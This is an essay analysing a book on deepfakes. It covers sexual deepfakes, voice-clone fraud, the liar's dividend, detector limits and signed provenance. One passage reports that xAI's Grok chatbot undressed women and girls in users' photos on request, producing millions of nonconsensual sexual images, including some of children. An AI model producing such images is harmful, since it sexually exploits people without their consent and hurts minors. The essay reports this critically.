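Two months after Schick's book came out, Ajder, Patrini and Cavalli (2020) reported in *Automating Image Abuse* that users had publicly shared 104,852 of these images by the end of July 2020. They treat this as an estimate of the number of women targeted. It could be too high, since one woman may appear in several images, but they think the true number is much higher because users kept an unknown number of images private. Their company later raised its estimate to more than 680,000 people, according to Rappler. In a poll of the bot's users, 63% said they wanted to undress women they knew in real life and only 16% said celebrities, according to The Independent's *Naked 'deepfake' photos of thousands of women shared online*. A few of the images appeared to show children.

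### Whether familiarity removes the harm

Wiblin suggested that this form of harassment may become less effective once people have seen enough fake videos to stop treating them as evidence. Schick called this very optimistic. She said that women had suffered from crudely edited fake pornography for as long as Photoshop had existed, and that the women she knew of who had been through it agreed it was devastating. She asked Wiblin to imagine telling a teenage girl not to worry about a video going around her school because everyone knew it was fake.

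Wiblin and Schick were partly talking about different harms. Wiblin's point applies to reputation. An employer who finds a video of a woman on Google may turn her down if they believe it, but may not if they assume it is fake. Schick's is about the humiliation and fear caused by people making and sharing a sexual image of someone without their consent. Mahr's *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power* (2026) develops this second argument. Unlike a political forgery, which mainly wrongs the viewers it fools, a sexual one mainly wrongs the person it shows. Its maker often wants to demonstrate power over her, and can do so even if nobody believes the image.

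Better detection or a clear label therefore does not fix the problem. Even the paid version of DeepNude put a small "fake" mark on its pictures. Realism can still make things worse. Mahr writes that few people believed the Ayyub video, but Ayyub thought an average viewer would believe it, which was part of what distressed her. She was still afraid even though her family and friends never doubted her.

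### Grok and the new laws

Schick's side of this argument gained strong support after Elon Musk's company xAI gave its chatbot Grok a feature for altering images on X in late December 2025. Users soon found they could make it undress people in photographs, often by asking in a public reply under a woman's own post. Anyone who read the request knew the result was fake, but the images still caused international outrage, and victims have sued.

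*X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that users made millions of these images, mostly of women and girls. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate's count of about 23,000 sexualized images of children. Schick's experts had expected hundreds of thousands of videos after years of growth. One popular product generated more images than that within weeks, so their forecast was too high for videos and far too low for the abuse as a whole.

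xAI announced restrictions in January 2026. In June, Wired still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, as Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported. Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in November. They allege that the company deliberately gave Grok weak safeguards to attract users. SpaceX had already told investors that legal risks connected with Grok could cost it more than €460 million.

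More laws against deepfake pornography have passed since Schick told Wiblin that no country had a national one, though South Korea had already made it a crime in June 2020. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI forgeries. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. This addresses Schick's complaint that an actress could get a video removed faster if the pornography company claimed copyright than if she objected herself.

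The act punishes publication, so it does not cover a man who uses a bot to make a fake nude of a colleague and keeps the picture to himself. It also defines a forgery as an image that a reasonable person could not distinguish from a real one, so an obviously artificial image may fall outside the law even though it can still harm the victim.

The European Union has targeted the tools themselves with an amendment to its AI Act that bans AI "nudification" apps and has applied since December 2, 2026. It is too early to know whether the ban works, and the history of FakeApp and DeepNude suggests that copies of the software will survive outside the reach of European regulators. The ban could still keep such features out of mainstream products such as Grok, where users have already found them. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule. The Digital Services Act already obliges large platforms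 to reduce systemic risks, and she treats the European Commission's investigation of X as a test of whether it can enforce that duty.

### Voice clones and video calls

Fraud fits Schick's argument about deception more closely, because a thief gets nothing unless someone believes the forgery. Her main example is a theft from a British energy firm in March 2019. The firm's chief executive took a call from a man who had the accent and way of speaking of the head of its German parent company, and who told him to pay a Hungarian supplier. He recognized the voice and sent $243,000, which the thieves then moved to accounts elsewhere. According to the Wall Street Journal, they called again to say that the parent company had reimbursed the money, and a third time to ask for another payment. He refused because he had become suspicious when no reimbursement arrived and the call came from an Austrian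 number.

The firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, covered the loss and said the thieves had used AI to clone the voice. Nobody has released a recording, and Ajder and colleagues found no concrete evidence of synthetic audio in this or similar cases. A good mimic could have made the same call. Schick says "allegedly" but also calls the theft the first serious reported case of deepfake audio fraud. She gives the loss as €250,000, which is somewhat too high.

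Schick predicted from this case that AI would soon be able to copy anyone's voice or face at almost no cost. She was right about the technology. In 2019, sellers were already offering custom voice clones for $10 per 50 words, and once cloning a voice took only a few seconds of recorded speech, thieves no longer needed targets who had given hours of interviews.

The theft from the engineering firm Arup in early 2024 is much better evidence of what this makes possible. An employee in the Hong Kong office received a message, supposedly from the chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction. The employee suspected a scam until a video call in which the other participants looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The call persuaded someone whom a written message had not, as Schick had feared video would. The employee made 15 transfers totalling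 HK$200 million (about $25 million), roughly a hundred times the energy firm's loss. Hong Kong police said the participants were deepfakes, and Arup later confirmed that the thieves had used fake voices and images.

One large theft does not show how common the method is. Thieves impersonated bosses and suppliers long before they could clone voices, and in 2019 victims told the FBI they had lost about $1.7 billion to business scams conducted largely by email. For 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from internet crime. For the first time, it counted complaints involving AI separately. There were more than 22,000, with losses of about $893 million, or roughly 4% of the total.

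That 4% is based on what victims reported rather than a count of confirmed deepfakes. It misses some AI fraud because many people cannot tell whether the voice on the phone was synthetic. Thieves also use AI to write messages and invent investment schemes, so cloned voices and faces account for only part of the $893 million.

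## Denial of real recordings, and the book's remedies

A guilty person can benefit when people doubt a real recording. Two American law professors, Chesney and Citron (2019), named this benefit the liar's dividend in *Deep Fakes*. It grows "in proportion to success in educating the public", because the more people learn that software can fake video convincingly, the more believable it sounds when someone caught on camera calls the footage fake. Chesney and Citron add that deepfakes give people an excuse to reject facts they dislike.

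Schick considers the denial of real recordings a harm that deepfakes were causing before they became common. She told Wiblin and Harris that people often sent her a video they disliked, such as one of Donald Trump, and insisted it was a deepfake, though it usually was not.

### Gabon, George Floyd and a Malaysian minister

Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, had a stroke in October 2018 while visiting Saudi Arabia, and Gabonese people did not hear from him for more than two months. On New Year's Eve his government broadcast a two-minute recorded address. His right arm seemed partly paralyzed, his eyes were unfocused and he slurred his words, according to African Arguments' *Gabon’s coup may be over, but its many crises are not* (2019). Bruno Ben Moubamba, a politician who had twice run against Bongo, called the video a deepfake because the eyes moved out of step with the jaw. Other critics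 noticed that Bongo blinked only about 13 times, less than half the normal rate. A week after the broadcast, soldiers seized the state television station and announced that they had taken power, but the coup failed within hours.

According to Schick, viewers decided the video was a deepfake and that Bongo was dead, and this "led to an attempted coup". The forensic evidence suggests the video was real. In Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video* (2019), the digital forensics expert Hany Farid said that something looked wrong, while the detection company Deeptrace did not believe it was a deepfake. Neither would give a definite verdict. MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad* notes that forensic analysis has not shown the video to be a deepfake, and attributes Bongo's appearance to makeup, poor health and cosmetic surgery. Bongo later returned to public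 life and ruled until a coup removed him in 2023.

The soldiers' own statements also contradict Schick's account. Their leader, Lieutenant Kelly Ondo Obiang, described Bongo as "a patient devoid of many of his physical and mental faculties". He said the address had "reinforced doubts" about the president's ability to govern, DW reported. Obiang evidently believed he had watched the real Bongo, and thought him too ill to rule. There were other reasons for unrest. In November, the Constitutional Court had changed the constitution, without a vote, so that Bongo's absence would not force an election. Many people also thought he had lost the last one. The deepfake rumor may have added to the tension, but there is no good evidence that it caused the coup. Schick also said the episode did not turn violent, but the government reported killing two of the soldiers.

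Gabon is an awkward example of the liar's dividend because the people who called the recording fake were not trying to escape blame. They opposed a secretive government that had given them good reason to be suspicious.

Schick's American example is clearer. In June 2020 Winnie Heartstrong, a Republican candidate for Congress in Missouri, published a 23-page report on the video of George Floyd's death under a police officer's knee. The Hill's *GOP House candidate publishes 23-page report claiming George Floyd death was deepfake* reports her claim that everyone in the video was a digital composite of two or more real people. She also claimed that Floyd had died long before. Duke (2020) noted in *Fact Check* that two autopsies and footage from several angles showed otherwise.

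Schick admitted that Heartstrong had little influence, but she thought that by 2024 or 2030 a more popular figure might persuade many people with such a story. The Floyd case also shows why this is difficult, since a forger would have had to fake several recordings that agreed with each other, as well as the autopsies and the witnesses. Two weeks after Schick's interview appeared, a jury that had repeatedly watched the footage convicted the officer of murder.

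In Malaysia, where gay sex is illegal, clips leaked in 2019 allegedly showed the economic affairs minister, Azmin Ali, with another man. The government called them deepfakes. Schick describes the video as authentic, but CGTN's *'Deepfake' videos online almost double in less than a year* (2019) reports that experts had not reached a conclusion by that October. She says the minister escaped punishment while the other man, who had said the video was real, went to prison. Police did arrest the man, but released him on bail after several days. With the video's authenticity unsettled, the case shows that a powerful man could deny a recording and keep his job, but does not establish that he lied.

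### Who gains from denial

Wiblin's argument that people managed before recordings existed applies to denial as well, since courts and newspapers could again rely on witnesses they trust. But he acknowledged that software can now invent people and write their testimony, so someone who dismisses a video can dismiss the witnesses too. This is a bigger problem online than in court, where witnesses appear in person and lawyers can question them.

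Wiblin also suggested that deniability could protect privacy. Cameras and microphones are everywhere, and someone recorded in a private moment could now say that AI had made the recording. He thought the Malaysian case supported this view, because if the minister did have sex with a man, he had done nothing wrong, and the excuse protected him from an unjust law.

Schick agreed that the law was unjust, but replied that the same excuse would work for a minister filmed taking a bribe or massacring civilians. She thinks the success of a denial depends on the power of the person making it. Someone with lawyers, a public platform and loyal followers can get their version of events believed, but a woman whose blackmailer demands $1,000 to keep a fake pornographic video offline has none of these. Schick also cites Witness, an organization that helps civilians film human rights abuses. It expects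 manipulated media to put these civilians in more danger, because governments can dismiss what they record.

Schick's reply is persuasive about who benefits most, although the Malaysian case supports it less than she suggests. The two men differed in power, but they also responded differently, one denying the video and the other confirming it. Wiblin pointed out that both might have escaped punishment if both had denied it.

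### Experiments on crying fake

In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether politicians gain from calling true stories fake. They ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants learned about a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. Most read about it, but in two experiments some watched a video. Some participants then saw an invented response in which the politician claimed the story was false. One version appealed to general uncertainty about what is true, and another urged supporters to rally against the politician's opponents.

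After a written report, both versions raised support for the politician by about 0.2 standard deviations, a moderate effect for a single statement. In the first experiment, the share of participants who would not support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Even people from the opposing party became less hostile.

When participants had watched a video, the claims made no clear difference in three of four comparisons. In the fourth, from November 2022, the appeal to supporters raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. By then only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, compared with 22% in early 2021. This fits Chesney and Citron's prediction that awareness makes denial easier. But the midterm elections had also just taken place, which may have made people more partisan, and the participants came from a different survey platform.

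These results complicate Schick's argument, because the trust in video that worries her also makes a real video hard to deny. The experiments also give little sign that deepfakes created the advantage of claiming misinformation. Such claims worked better than apologizing, but not significantly better than a plain denial, which politicians have always been able to make. They also did not reduce trust in the media compared with saying nothing. This is weak evidence against Schick's fear of general cynicism, since hearing one or two denials in a survey is very different from hearing them for years.

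Chesney and Citron's mechanism has some direct support. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow reported in 2022 that warning people about deepfakes made them more likely to disbelieve real political videos but no better at recognizing fake ones.

These experiments all predate the tools that can turn a typed sentence into a convincing video. More recent evidence is mostly individual cases. In September 2025, reporters asked Trump about a video of someone throwing a bag out of a White House window. His staff had already said it showed maintenance work, but Trump said the video was probably AI-generated. He added that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI.

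A leader can also avoid blame without disputing that the footage is real. In February 2026 a Tomahawk missile hit an Iranian elementary school and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Trump at first suggested that another country might have fired it, and Iran released video as evidence that the missile was American, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*. In the same report, from October 2026, Farid estimated that half of the content widely viewed online is fake. If he is right, viewers have good reason to be suspicious, but his estimate does not measure how often they reject real content.

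### The advice in the last chapter

Schick's closing advice is to understand the problem, defend against it and fight back. Understanding means learning how governments and others use disinformation and describing it in precise terms. Defense includes supporting journalism and fact-checkers, adopting technical tools and regulating AI. To fight back, media companies and social networks should work together to expose disinformation campaigns, according to Reaction.

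Teaching people about deepfakes can make the liar's dividend worse. Schick acknowledged this "catch-22" in 2021, when she said that such teaching is essential but also makes people doubt real media. She liked a website where visitors guessed whether a clip of the podcaster Joe Rogan's voice was real or synthetic. This lets people experience the technology harmlessly, although they may still come away doubting real voices. The evidence for fact-checking is better. In a further experiment, Schiff and her co-authors found that a fact-check could eliminate what a politician gained by falsely claiming that a recording was fake.

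Schick presents Estonia, which has faced Russian disinformation since the 2000s, as a model of how a whole society can respond. She compares its approach to a castle with a moat and several walls. Children study disinformation at school, volunteers known as "elves" counter it online, and the government has a strategy for psychological warfare. She believes this has worked, but she offers no measure of what Estonians would have believed without it. She recognizes that Estonia is small and fairly homogeneous and has an obvious foreign adversary. In the United States, where much of the disinformation is domestic, a program like Estonia's would have to teach children to distrust claims from one of their country's political parties. Many parents would see that as propaganda.

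Schick opposes banning deepfakes outright, because a ban would also affect satire and legitimate businesses. She suggests consent as a guiding principle, with clear labels where consent makes no sense, as in satire. Chesney and Citron also reject a general ban. They argue that the US Constitution protects much false speech and that officials could use such a law against their critics.

Schick similarly warned that China's government could dismiss genuine footage of abuses in Xinjiang as fake. She told Wiblin that China had outlawed deepfakes completely, but this overstates its 2020 rules, which required labels on synthetic media and prohibited using it for fake news. Her concern still applies to these narrower rules, because the government still decides what counts as fake.

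Only one of the book's seven chapters gives advice, and that advice is hard to act on. Schick says that journalism, education, technology and law all matter, but not which to fund first or how to tell whether they are working. A short introduction to a new subject does not have to be a policy manual, and warning people early was useful in itself, but a problem as large as the one she describes needs priorities. Her most specific proposals are technical, and they are easier to assess.

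### Why detectors fail on new fakes

A deepfake detector is usually a neural network that developers train on thousands of real and fake videos. It learns whatever separates the two groups, such as slight blurring where a new face meets the original head. Many of these traces come from the particular software that made the fakes. New software leaves different traces, and social networks can erase them when they compress a video. Forgers can also test their work against a detector and adjust it until it passes.

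Schick explained this problem to Wiblin and Harris using the example of a Facebook contest with a $500,000 prize. She recalled that the winner had claimed 90% accuracy, but only on the kind of data used in training. In fact, the best score on Facebook's public test videos was about 83%, and the winning model classified only 65% of a hidden set correctly, where guessing would have got about half right. Newer detectors have the same weakness. In 2025 Nuria Chandra and colleagues tested open-source detectors on fakes that had circulated online the year before. The detectors' scores on a standard measure were 45% to 50% lower than on older test sets.

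Even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million videos are fake, and a detector is right 90% of the time about both real and fake ones. It will catch 900 fakes but also flag 99,900 real videos, so more than 99% of its alarms will be false. Each false alarm could help someone deny a genuine recording. An alarm is more reliable when a journalist is checking a single clip that is already suspicious, so detectors are more useful for investigations than for filtering the whole internet.

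Schick concluded that detection can only reduce the risk. Her book described cameras with chips that certify what they record, and by 2021 she was putting more emphasis on authenticating real media, which she called the long-term solution.

### How signed provenance works

Provenance is a verifiable record of where a piece of media came from and how it has changed. Schick pointed to the Adobe-led Content Authenticity Initiative and a related alliance, C2PA, which now maintains the main technical standard. The partners she praised included Truepic, which sells tools for authenticating images.

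Under the standard, a camera computes a hash, a short code that changes if even one pixel of the picture does. It puts the hash in a record that can also include the time, the place and the type of device. The camera signs this record with a secret key stored in its hardware, and a certificate confirms that the key belongs to a trusted manufacturer. If someone later crops the picture in compatible software, the program adds a signed entry describing the change. A viewer's software recomputes the hash and checks the signatures, and the check fails if anything has changed without a record.

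A valid signature shows which device or program signed a file and that nobody has secretly altered it since. It does not show that the scene was real, because someone can point a signing camera at a screen playing a deepfake. Cameras can also have flaws. Nikon revoked its certificates in 2025 after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign a picture it had not taken. A missing signature does not show that a recording is fake, since most genuine recordings have none. If audiences start to expect signatures, the activists Witness supports could be worse off, because they often film on cheap phones and may have to remove details that would identify them.

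In 2019 Chesney and Citron predicted that provenance would be of limited use until one system was widespread and the major platforms required it. Schick likewise thought adoption would be harder than the engineering, and noted that Facebook was absent. In 2024 its owner, Meta, joined the group that runs C2PA. Leica and Sony have sold cameras that sign pictures, and since 2025 Google's Pixel 10 phone has signed every photo by default. Adobe, OpenAI and Google also attach signed records to AI-generated images.

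Viewers seldom see these signed records. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a signed record to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video was not real, in a notice in the description. No platform requires a signature on ordinary uploads, so Chesney and Citron's condition is still unmet.

Most of the laws in force at the end of 2026 deal with labeling fakes. Since September 2025, China has required both visible labels and hidden markers on AI-generated content. The European Union's AI Act has required similar markers since August 2026, although generators already on the market got a few extra months. The Act also requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them, with lighter rules for art and satire. The United States has no general federal labeling law.

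Labels on synthetic media do little against the liar's dividend, because someone who wants to deny a real video can claim the forger removed the label. A law California passed in 2025 comes closer to what Schick proposed. From January 2027, it will require large platforms to show users any available provenance data. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones sold in the state will have to let people attach such data to what they record.
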